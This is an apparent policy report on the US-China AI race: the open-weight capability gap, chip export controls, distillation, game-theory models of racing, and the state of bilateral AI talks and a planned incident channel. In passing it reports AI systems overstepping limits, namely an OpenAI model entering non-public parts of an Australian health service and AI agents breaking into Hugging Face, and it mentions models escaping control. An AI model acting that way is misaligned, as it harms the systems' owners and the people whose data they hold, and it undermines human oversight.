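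China's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on this index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days before Kimi's release. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days, because no one had released a better open-weight model in about a month. Anthropic's newest public model, Fable 5.2, scored 368.

This method gives the date when the leader was at the follower's present level, which is different from how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from June, when the Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched an OpenAI model from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model was by then nine points ahead.

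Other researchers have measured narrower abilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and the British AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measure hacking ability. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports an estimate of the gap by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks, eight of which have private questions.

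| What the estimate covers | Gap in months | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, 3 December 2026 | 3 | Raschka |
| General ability, average for early 2026 | 4 | Epoch AI |
| Length of tasks, September 2026 | 4.4 | Tom's Hardware, from Mozilla |
| Hacking, July 2026 | 4–7 | AISI |
| Hacking, October 2026 | 6–7 | Epoch AI |
| Public benchmarks | 4–6 | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Private benchmarks | 8–10 | *How far behind are open models?* |
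| Trump's estimate, September 2026 | 12–18 | Fakti.bg |

The estimates differ partly because Chinese models are better at some things than others. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, scored close to Western models on popular tests but lagged far behind in hacking and mathematics, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. Developers can also train models to do well on public tests, or include the questions in the training data by accident, which probably explains why the gap is almost twice as large on private tests. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought the model did better on tests than it would in practical use, and estimated that it was at least four months behind, and more likely six.

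Hardware also limits who can run open-weight models. Anyone can download Kimi K3, but Mozilla's set-up for running it lists at least 64 AI chips. The best open-weight model that fits on one server scores ten points below the top model. The headline figures therefore understate how far behind a small criminal group is, unless it rents the chips.

The measured gaps all exclude models that companies have not released. Trump did not explain his figure and may have been thinking of those models or of chips. In January he said America was leading "by a lot", a claim that *Trump says the U.S. leads China 'by a lot' in AI* (Tuquero, 2026) rated half true. Experts put the American lead in models at a few months, but the advantage in the number and quality of chips was much larger.

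### Controls on chips

The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since 2022, with several reversals. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* describes most of the steps.

- In October 2022 the Commerce Department imposed sweeping restrictions on the sale of advanced chips to China.
- A year later it tightened them, because Nvidia and others had designed chips that fell just below the limits. It also restricted sales to Chinese companies' operations abroad.
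- In December 2024 it put 140 more organisations on its trade blacklist and tightened the rules on chipmaking equipment, as Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024) explains.
- In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring licences worldwide. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce it.
- In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the rules. It reversed that decision three months later, according to Becher (2025), in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.
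- In late 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China the more powerful H200, with officials judging each licence application separately.

The Trump administration approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. But in July a Commerce Department official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*).

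Chinese companies also rent an estimated 24% of China's AI computing power from data centres abroad and get another 22% from smuggled chips, according to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank cited in Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*, a Wall Street Journal report. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China, roughly the output of one and a half large nuclear reactors.

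Chip smugglers can be hard to catch. In December 2025 an American officer visited a warehouse in Southeast Asia to check that a company still had its Nvidia-powered servers. According to prosecutors, the company showed the officer dummy servers with stickers peeled from the real ones, which it had sent to China. The United States had only eight such officers worldwide last year and plans to have 20 by the end of 2026.

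The rule of 16 November 2026 closes the legal route, which is to rent computing power. It requires suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to a data centre anywhere that gives Chinese-headquartered companies more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, far fewer than developers use to train frontier models. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that the limit applies to the combined total across linked data centres, so a company cannot avoid it by splitting its work among them.

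The rule also covers chips already installed in data centres. Operators have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence or drop their Chinese customers. Chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now generally need a licence too, because American officials think smugglers use those countries. An exemption for systems that recommend products or videos may be hard to police, because Alibaba and ByteDance run such systems and also build advanced AI models.

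How well the rule works depends largely on enforcement. A Dubai-based company that supplies Alibaba dropped a $49 million land deal in Malaysia the day after the rule took effect, which suggests that businesses take it seriously. But people in the industry told the Journal that some smaller operators with only Chinese customers might find it more profitable to smuggle their chips into China.

Beijing objected strongly to the US rule restricting remote access to advanced chips but has been slow to retaliate. The Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted and accused it of departing from what Xi and Trump had agreed (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). The Foreign Ministry called the rule "economic coercion" (Global Times, *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*). Xi then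 gave Trump a rare airport welcome.

The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* explains this restraint. An economist it interviewed thinks Chinese officials blame the new rule on divisions within the Trump administration and want to keep Trump on their side. China could also retaliate powerfully, above all by restricting rare earth exports, but doing so would probably end a trade truce that runs until 10 January 2027. So far, the chip dispute has strained cooperation on AI but not stopped it.

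### Controls on models, and distillation

In June 2026, Washington also used export-control powers on a model itself, in an order suspending Anthropic's Fable 5. Anthropic has since released newer versions to the public. The order still matters for cooperation because limits on foreign access also affect scientists in friendly countries and anyone abroad who wants to test a model for dangers.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. A developer can send an American model a very large number of questions and train its own model to produce similar answers. This is much cheaper than developing every ability from scratch. It is also harder to control than the sale of chips, because it requires only access to the model.

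The dispute grew after Kimi K3 came out in July 2026. Bessent said the administration would investigate whether Chinese companies were training on the outputs of American models. Trump did not directly accuse China when a reporter asked him whether it was stealing American intellectual property. He replied, "They're looking at us, and we're looking at them" (IANS, *US ahead of China in AI*, 2026).

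The public evidence on whether Kimi K3 was trained by distillation is mostly indirect. The Decoder says that its weakness in hacking and mathematics could be a sign of distillation, but the same pattern would appear if the company had focused on abilities that popular tests measure. Mowshowitz is confident that the developers distilled Anthropic's Claude, but thinks much else contributed to the model's performance. Kimi K3 had 2.8 trillion parameters, making it the largest open-weight model yet, and its size explains many of its gains. Its estimated score on Epoch AI's index was also exactly on the trend line for Chinese models. That counts against a sudden improvement from copying, though earlier Chinese models may have used distillation too.

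Americans also disagree about whether distillation is wrong. Supporters of open-weight models increasingly call it a legitimate technique, while the administration treats unauthorised distillation as a form of theft.

Chinese reliance on distillation, or training on the outputs of American models, matters for any agreement. If Chinese developers rely on it heavily, an American slowdown would slow them too, and the United States would lose less by being careful on its own. If they need it only a little, they could catch up during an American pause. Even the suspicion of distillation gives American companies a reason to keep Chinese users away from their models, including researchers who want to study safety.

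### Two small games

A simple game shows how the value of winning affects cooperation. Suppose each country can either be careful, which slows its AI development, or race. If both are careful, each gets 3 points. If both race, each gets 1. A country that is careful while the other races gets 0. The game has two versions, which differ only in how many points a country gets if it races while the other is careful.

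| Own choice | Other is careful | Other races |
|---|---|---|
| Be careful | 3 | 0 |
| Race, first game | 4 | 1 |
| Race, second game | 2 | 1 |

Suppose one government thinks the other will be careful with probability *p*. If the first government is careful, it gets 3 points when the other is careful too and 0 otherwise, so it averages 3*p* points.

In the first game, racing gives a government an average of 4*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, points, which is always one more than being careful. A government would therefore race even if it were certain that the other would be careful. Both countries race and get 1 point each, although each would get 3 if both were careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

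In the second game, racing gives 2*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*) points, or 1 + *p*. Care is better when 3*p* > 1 + *p*, or when *p* is more than one half. At 40%, care gives 1.2 points and racing gives 1.4. At 60%, care gives 1.8 and racing gives 1.6. This game is called a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if everyone keeps to the plan.

Beliefs about the other side therefore change the best choice only in the second game. Better information, meetings between scientists, or anything else that makes each government more confident that the other will be careful could be enough for cooperation in that game. In the first game, the two countries would have to change the payoffs. A penalty of more than one point for racing would be enough, if someone could detect the racing and impose the penalty.

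The change from one game to the other is gradual. If racing alone is worth *t* points, care is the better choice when *p*, the probability that the other government takes care, is more than 1/(4 − *t*). At 2.5 points, a government needs to be more than 67% sure that the other will take care, and at 2.8 points more than 83% sure. At 3 points or more, care is not the better choice even if the government is certain that the other will take care.

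A government's view of AI mostly determines which game it thinks it is playing. Trump described the first game in September when he said, "Whoever wins AI wins," according to Anews' *Trump opposes slowing down AI development amid competition with China* (2026). Someone who thinks a rushed system could escape control and harm its own makers would value winning much less, and would be closer to the second game. *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (Volz and Metz, 2026) reports that both countries see the race as decisive for military, technological and economic power. Reassurance may therefore do little good until there is evidence that rushed AI is dangerous to everyone.

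The two governments may also see the competition as different games. If the United States sees it as the first game and China knows this, China should expect the United States to race and will race too, even if it would have preferred that both be careful.

Cooperation is easier when the game is repeated. In the first game, a country that starts racing after both have been careful gains one point once. If the other country then races in every later round, the cheater loses two points each time. Cheating therefore leaves a country worse off if its government values the next round at more than a third of the present one. But the threat of retaliation only works if the other country notices the cheating and there is a next round. A government that expects the first superintelligence to settle the competition has little reason to worry about later punishment.

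### What "Racing to the Precipice" adds

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a more detailed model, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a certain level of ability and chooses a level of precaution from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The team with the highest ability minus precaution wins, and its level of precaution is the probability that its AI will be safe.

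Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is "enmity". A team doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0, but considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose two teams know each other's abilities, and the leader is ahead by *d* and takes precautions *s*. The weaker team can overtake only by cutting its own precautions to just below *s* − *d*, which gives it roughly that chance of winning safely. If it accepts defeat, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*), so it will do so as long as *s* is no more than *d*/*e*. The leader can therefore take precautions of *d*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, without being overtaken. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader takes precautions of 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. If enmity doubles, the chance of disaster rises to 80%. If the lead grows to 0.5 instead,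 the leader can take complete precautions.

The paper also finds that adding teams can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. The danger also grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's abilities. Teams that know they are close in ability have a strong reason to cut precautions, whereas uncertain teams may be more cautious than the race requires. If so, frequent news that China is only three months behind could be harmful. This result is only about knowledge of abilities, and the paper doesn't cover agreements that let each side check the other's precautions.

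Several of the model's assumptions fit the present race poorly. In the model, the first team to finish wins everything, but American and Chinese companies have so far released a series of AI systems within months of each other. The model also treats every precaution as slowing a team down, although some safety work makes products more reliable. And in the model only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, but a second-place system could still help someone make a weapon. The model is therefore more useful for understanding the pressures on racing teams than for forecasting, and its percentages are not predictions.

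### Does a large lead buy time for safety?

A lead can give a country time to take precautions. In the Armstrong model, a leader that is far enough ahead can take complete precautions and still win. The second of the two small games gives a similar result. If a comfortable lead means that being careful alone scores half a point instead of zero, a government needs to be only 33% sure that the other will be careful, down from 50%, before it chooses to be careful too.

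When Anthropic restricted access to Mythos in April, for example, it gave selected organisations time to repair their software before attackers had the same hacking abilities. Epoch AI estimates that defenders have about six or seven months before an open-weight model catches up.

That time is short, and it runs out for everyone at once. Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that free models have already made it pointless to debate who may use Mythos. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or risky biology tasks in a safety group's evaluation. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, could turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. But Uren goes too far, because a few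 months still help people who are ready to repair their systems.

A more serious problem is that a lead gives a country extra time for safety only if the country gives up some of that lead. A government that always wants to stay equally far ahead gets no extra time. If the United States is three months ahead and pauses for four, it falls behind. *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026) reports that Trump said winning would help to deal with AI's risks. But when a reporter asked whether the industry should slow down, he answered that he wanted to keep the lead.

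Trying to keep a lead can also speed up AI development in both countries. The evidence for this is stronger for the United States than for China. American officials regularly respond to Chinese progress by calling for faster development. China's government does not appear to be racing to build superintelligence, although American restrictions give it a reason to develop its own chips.

The best safety argument for export controls is that if China has fewer chips, American companies could take more care and still stay ahead. But the November rule may widen the American lead partly by speeding up American companies. Mint reports that the chips Chinese companies have been renting in Southeast Asia could go to American companies, which are struggling to build enough data centres at home.

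A lead may also make the leading country less interested in talking. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) reported that, before the September summit, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Antena 3's *SUA și China nu vor colabora pentru dezvoltarea AI* reported that he said afterwards he would rather not combine the two countries' efforts, because a country in front doesn't give its rival access. China has reason to suspect that any limit agreed now would keep it in second place.

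On balance, the lead makes it easier for the United States to be cautious. The argument that the lead gives it time is sound, but it is a poor defence of current policy because Washington has not committed to using that time for safety.

### The race in American domestic politics

American politicians argue against strict AI rules whether they see the country's lead over China as large or small. Trump says that America is far ahead and that companies need regulation under which they "can continue to lead", according to IANS's *US way ahead of China in AI, says Trump* (2026). After the Chinese model Kimi K3 came out, his adviser David Sacks argued that the United States must not let excessive regulation slow it down, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. If politicians oppose strict rules whatever the size of the lead, its size cannot be their main reason.

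IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Claims Overregulation Will Allow China To Beat US* reports that in 2025 Trump warned that overregulation would let China beat the United States in AI, and proposed a single federal standard. He used the same reasoning against international rules at the United Nations in September 2026, where he rejected a "globalist scheme to control AI", according to Republic World's *'Goodbye AI, Hello Super Intelligence'*. In Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*, he suggests that people who criticise AI may be helping China. Such suggestions make it harder for Americans to propose even modest safeguards without seeming disloyal.

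Companies use talk of an AI race to serve their own interests. In November 2025, Jensen Huang of Nvidia said that China was "going to win the AI race", partly because of export restrictions. He soon revised this to say that China was "nanoseconds behind". *Is China about to win the AI race* (Nolan, 2025) notes that Huang may have a vested interest, since Nvidia would like to sell more chips in China. Members of Congress such as Senator Jim Banks use the same fear of China winning to argue for tighter export controls. Mowshowitz mocks the idea that Americans should respond to better Chinese models by selling China the chips to run them and build better ones.

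Whether competition with China is a fair reason to oppose an AI rule depends on how long the rule would delay American developers. With a lead of three to seven months, the United States could lose its advantage if a rule delayed it by half a year, but not if an audit took a few weeks. Politicians who invoke China against a rule rarely say how long they expect the rule to delay development, so voters cannot judge whether the objection applies.

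The next Congress may make cooperation both easier and harder. In The Straits Times, William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects Democrats to press for strict controls on advanced chips after they take over in January 2027. Those controls would give Beijing more reason to say that Washington wants to hold China back. But if Democrats also pass the audit or shutdown bills, Beijing would have less reason to say that Washington refuses to restrain its own developers.

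## What have US-China talks on AI produced so far?

Since 2023, the two governments have jointly promised to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, started a dialogue on AI, and agreed to create an incident channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. None of this limits what either country may build. The most far-reaching result of 2026 is an understanding that humans must take part in military decisions involving AI, but it is not in writing, and the only source for it is one American official.

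| Date | Occasion | Result on AI | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley summit | Recognition that frontier AI could do catastrophic harm | Joint declaration with many other countries |
| March and July 2024 | UN General Assembly | General principles, and help for developing countries | Two non-binding resolutions, both with American and Chinese support |
| May 2024 | Geneva talks | Exchange of views | Separate summaries |
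| November 2024 | Biden and Xi in Lima | Human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Written by both |
| May 2026 | Trump and Xi in Beijing | Agreement to start a dialogue | Chinese statement, remarks by Bessent |
| September 2026 | Trade talks in New York | First exchange under Trump | Chinese statement, remarks by Bessent |
| September 2026 | Trump and Xi in Washington | Dialogue and incident channel | Written by both |
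| November 2026 | Trump and Xi in Shenzhen | Human involvement in military decisions | Oral report by Bessent only |

### The first meetings

In November 2023, the United States and China signed the Bletchley Declaration with 26 other countries and the European Union at a summit in England. The signatories accepted that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, intentionally or not, and named cyberattacks and biotechnology as particular concerns. Two weeks later, Biden and Xi met near San Francisco and agreed to begin government talks on AI.

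Those talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Pakistan Today's *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) reproduces the Chinese Foreign Ministry's account. Yang Tao, who ran the ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology, and Tarun Chhabra, who handled technology at the National Security Council, led the American side.

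This mismatch helps explain the American complaint that China sent diplomats without technical expertise. But Yang also brought officials from the science ministry, the industry ministry, the internet regulator and the state's economic planner. The last three issued China's policy on AI agents two years later, so the delegation did include agencies that help make China's AI policy.

The Geneva meeting produced no joint statement and no date for a second meeting. Each side explained how it handled AI risks. China then objected to American restrictions on its AI industry, and the United States objected to China's misuse of AI. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) describes the meeting as focused on military applications. That is doubtful, because the Chinese summary mentions none and lists no defence ministry from either country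 among the participating agencies.

The two countries also supported each other's AI resolutions at the UN General Assembly in 2024. In March the Assembly adopted an American text on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, with China as a co-sponsor. In July it adopted a Chinese text on helping developing countries build up their AI abilities, with the United States as a co-sponsor. Neither resolution is binding or covers military AI. Each government got support for its preferred subject without the other having to give up much, so the resolutions are weak evidence of how the two would handle a real disagreement.

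### The promise on nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, at their last meeting before Biden left office, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written summaries, along with a vaguer line about developing military AI prudently. The nuclear statement is still the most specific commitment the two countries have made to each other about AI.

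The newsletter AI Safety in China treats the Lima promise as a product of the Geneva talks. The talks did come first, but the United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022, and American officials had publicly urged China and Russia to match it. Geneva probably helped, though Washington would have pursued the idea anyway. The United States gave up nothing new in Lima, so the gain was that China made the promise too.

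The promise covers only the final decision, so both countries can still use AI in warning systems and planning. Chinese scholars see it as something to build on. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University wants other nuclear powers to join and the two governments to write more detailed rules, but he considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command unrealistic. Neither government appears to have published such rules.

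Official talks then lapsed. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, China signed a declaration on inclusive AI that the United States refused to sign. When Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, that October, they listed AI as a promising area for cooperation, according to World Journal, a Chinese-language newspaper in the United States. But no formal discussion of AI risks followed for nearly a year.

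### How the talks restarted

After Trump visited Beijing on 13–15 May 2026, China's Foreign Ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, but it gave no agenda. AI Safety in China reports that Bessent ranked planned talks on "AI protocols" among the summit's three most important achievements and said they would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, such as terrorists and criminals. Before the summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had suggested a broader goal, a "race to the top" on safety.

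Bessent also thought the United States was negotiating from strength. In The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, he doubted there would be any discussions if China were leading, and said the United States would write its own best practices and values into the rules and then "roll those out to the world". Asia Times (2026) reported in July that Chinese state media and commentators believed the opposite, that Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand. Both explanations let a government talk to its rival without looking weak at home, but they conflict on which side needed the talks more.

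Bessent expected the first session within four to eight weeks, but it took about four months. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed AI in New York in September, a few days before Xi's state visit to Washington. According to Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site, the discussion was part of trade consultations that also covered tariff cuts, new councils on trade and investment, and an extension of the trade truce.

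Bessent and He are far more senior than the officials who met in Geneva in 2024 and have direct access to their presidents, so they can make commitments that a department head could not. But neither is an AI specialist, and AI is now on the same agenda as tariffs. If the trade truce collapses, the AI talks could end too. Either government could also start trading safety measures for commercial concessions, which would make it harder to tell whether it wanted the measures at all.

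### The Washington agreement, line by line

Trump and Xi agreed on the incident channel during the state visit of 23–25 September but issued no joint text. The table compares the White House fact sheet, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), with the Chinese version in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

| Point | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
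| Name | US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | A dialogue on AI |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | They "agreed to establish" it |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next session | "By November 2026" | "In November" |
| Incidents | Agreed to establish a channel for "SI incidents" | Agreed to establish a channel for "AI-related incidents" |

The two texts match on every important point, a closer match than the two governments achieved in May. Neither text commits anyone to test a model, share a test result or delay a release, and the only stated purpose is to exchange views.

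The two sides worded the dates differently. The Korea Times took the American phrase to mean the meeting between Trump and Xi planned for Shenzhen in November. The Chinese phrase, "the next round", sounds more like a separate session between officials. Washington could therefore regard a conversation in Shenzhen as fulfilling the promise while Beijing still expected officials to meet separately.

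The dispute over the name is mostly harmless. The White House announced that the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". China's Foreign Ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and kept using "artificial intelligence". Since the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for all AI, the two names should cover the same systems. A future agreement would still need to define the term, because others use it more narrowly.

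Both sides played down how much they had conceded. Trump said he was not looking to open up American AI to China, CBS News reported. On 28 September a foreign journalist asked Guo Jiakun, the Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson, whether the new arrangement reflected mainly American thinking and whether China was changing its position. Guo avoided the question, according to Taiwan's United Daily News. He repeated that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI and added that China was also willing to talk to the United States. Beijing evidently doesn't want developing countries to think it has replaced the UN with a private deal between two powers.

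Beijing also announced that the two militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. KBC's *China, US forge eight-point consensus after Xi-Trump talks* (2026) notes that the memorandum was separate from the eight points the leaders agreed on, one of which included the AI dialogue and incident channel.

### Shenzhen and the military understanding

Bessent gave the clearest account of what Washington wanted from the dialogue in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing test methods would be the first technical work in the official talks. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert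 Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that the Chinese summary of the dialogue listed neither subject. The speech is therefore evidence only of what the American side hoped to discuss.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and always keep AI under human control. It also mentions a planned "action plan" for stable relations but doesn't specify whether the plan will cover AI. It attributes nothing about AI to Trump and doesn't mention military decisions.

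The next day, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. He added that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

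Xi's remark about human control is consistent with what Bessent described, but doesn't confirm it. Xi had used almost the same words in Shanghai in July and at the White House in September, both times about AI in general. He may have agreed to more in private, or Bessent may have reported a general remark as a specific promise. Until Beijing confirms it, the military part is best treated as one participant's recollection.

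Bessent's wording also leaves room for disagreement. Both countries' warships carry guns that can automatically track and shoot at incoming missiles, because people are too slow. Each shot might need approval if humans must be involved in "any" military decision, but the guns are probably exempt if the rule covers only "major" actions. "Involved" is vague too. An officer who has two seconds to approve a machine's recommendation is involved but has little control. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it.

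Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, supports the principle but told VOA that too few people have worked out how AI errors could start or prolong a war. Liao also said that China's military has tried to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. Any military that wants speed, including the American military, has a reason to keep "involvement" as light as possible.

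The 2024 nuclear promise is narrower than the Shenzhen understanding but much firmer, because both governments wrote it down and it concerns a single, recognisable decision, the use of nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen understanding would matter more if it held, because armies use conventional weapons all the time, but so far it has too little content for either government to violate.

### Did the November round take place?

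It is unclear whether officials held the session they had promised for November. The United Daily News reported that the two sides had set it for 27 November, the day after Thanksgiving in the United States, and were discussing its agenda and participants as part of their trade consultations. In an opinion article for the Chinese magazine Caixin on 24 November, Gilad Abiri still described the session as due that month.

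By 5 December neither government seems to have published an account of the meeting or named anyone who attended. Officials may have met quietly or postponed the session, or Washington may have counted the talks in Shenzhen as the meeting. China's Commerce Ministry announced the New York exchange within days, so a week of silence makes a postponement more likely, but only somewhat, because a technical meeting without results would also give both sides little to announce.

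Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year in mid-December, at the G20 summit at Trump's golf club in Miami. Neither government appears to have announced plans to discuss AI there. If the November session did slip, Miami would be the obvious place to reschedule it or to name the people who will run the incident channel.

The military memorandum could also be ready for Miami, though progress has been slow. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that officials were still finalising it in November and that the US administration was divided over it. Defence officials met in Washington on 2–3 November to discuss crisis communication, and in Shanghai on 18–20 November to discuss dangerous encounters at sea. These talks are relevant to AI even if nobody mentions it, because commanders would need to reach each other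 quickly if an autonomous drone collided with a ship, and the incident channel may not cover military systems.

### What the incident channel still lacks

The incident channel is the most practical result of the talks, but as of December 2026 it is an agreement to build something. Bessent has said that either government should be able to notify the other swiftly of a serious incident involving its own models. EconoTimes and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, both found that the governments had not explained the details. The main gaps are these:

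- **The threshold.** Nobody has said which incidents are serious enough to report. Bessent's original proposal covered incidents that threaten national security, but the written texts refer to incidents of any kind.
- **The staff.** Neither government has named an office or person to send and receive alerts. A Treasury official could pass on a message but could not judge whether an AI agent was spreading through a power company's network.
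- **The content.** It is unclear whether an alert would include technical details that help the other side defend itself. Such details might also reveal a flaw that the other side could exploit.
- **The response.** Neither side has promised to reply, to help, or to hold back from retaliating while it investigates.

Recent incidents show how much depends on the threshold. In June 2026 an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during what the company called an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. The victim was in a third country and the harm was small, so Washington would probably not have told Beijing. The July break-in at Hugging Face is a harder case because it was serious and American AI agents caused it, but the victim was an American company. Beijing would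 surely have wanted to know, since the same agents could have gone on to Chinese systems.

A rule requiring each country to report incidents involving its own models would work much better for models that companies run on their own servers than for open-weight models. If criminals in a third country downloaded a Chinese open-weight model, removed its safeguards and used it to attack an American hospital, the Chinese government might know nothing about the attack.

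Even then, a government can only pass on incidents it knows about. Companies find most incidents first, and they have reasons to delay telling anyone. The channel would therefore depend on how quickly companies in each country report incidents to their own government. The September texts do not address this.

EconoTimes reports that Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, cites Cold War crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow as a precedent. He also warns that without shared criteria for alerts and a common understanding of how to respond, one country could mistake a technical failure for an attack, which the channel is meant to prevent. An early warning from the model's country of origin would make this mistake less likely, but only if the other side believed it. A government that had launched a real cyberattack could also claim that one of its models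 had escaped.

These gaps are normal for a two-month-old agreement, but they would be more worrying if they remained after another round of talks.

### The unofficial talks

Chinese and American scholars and scientists kept meeting even when their governments weren't. The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have run a dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. MacCarthy and Schonander credit it with helping to lay the groundwork for the Geneva talks. In 2026 Brookings published a report, drawn from these exchanges, on the risks of non-state actors using AI. The subject suits unofficial talks because participants can discuss terrorists and criminals without accusing each other's governments.

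Most participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety are computer scientists, and the leading ones have included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin. The series began in England in October 2023 and continued in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. The Beijing meeting in March 2024 produced the most concrete statement. It proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, seek power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its creators.

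In Venice that September, the scientists asked governments to prepare jointly for AI emergencies. Countries would register powerful models, disclose dangerous findings and agree on warning signs that should trigger action. In Shanghai in July 2025, they called for red lines that countries could verify.

Scientists from both countries have also worked on joint reports. China and the United States both nominated experts to the panel that advised on the first *International AI Safety Report*, led by Bengio and published in January 2025. Researchers from leading American companies and Chinese institutions, including Tsinghua, contributed to the Singapore Consensus of May 2025, which set out shared priorities for safety research. These documents record what experts think is true or worth studying and require no commitments from governments, which makes it easier for Chinese and American scientists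 to endorse them together.

In May 2026 an essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of the country's most respected foreign policy think tanks, cited the *International AI Safety Report* to argue that AI's abilities were advancing rapidly and that managing the risks had become a global issue. The essay also warned that loss of control could cause security problems in areas from nuclear weapons to finance, according to AI Safety in China. The essay doesn't set policy, but Chinese officials are more likely to read it than a scientific report of several hundred pages.

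### Which ideas reached governments?

Officials mostly took up the ideas that were easiest to carry out. Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for new official talks on AI in January 2026, and in May the two presidents agreed to hold them. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University proposed a communication mechanism for AI incidents on 12 May. Kyle Chan of Brookings wanted official communication channels on AI risks and limited sharing of information about incidents. In September the two governments agreed to create a channel for AI incidents.

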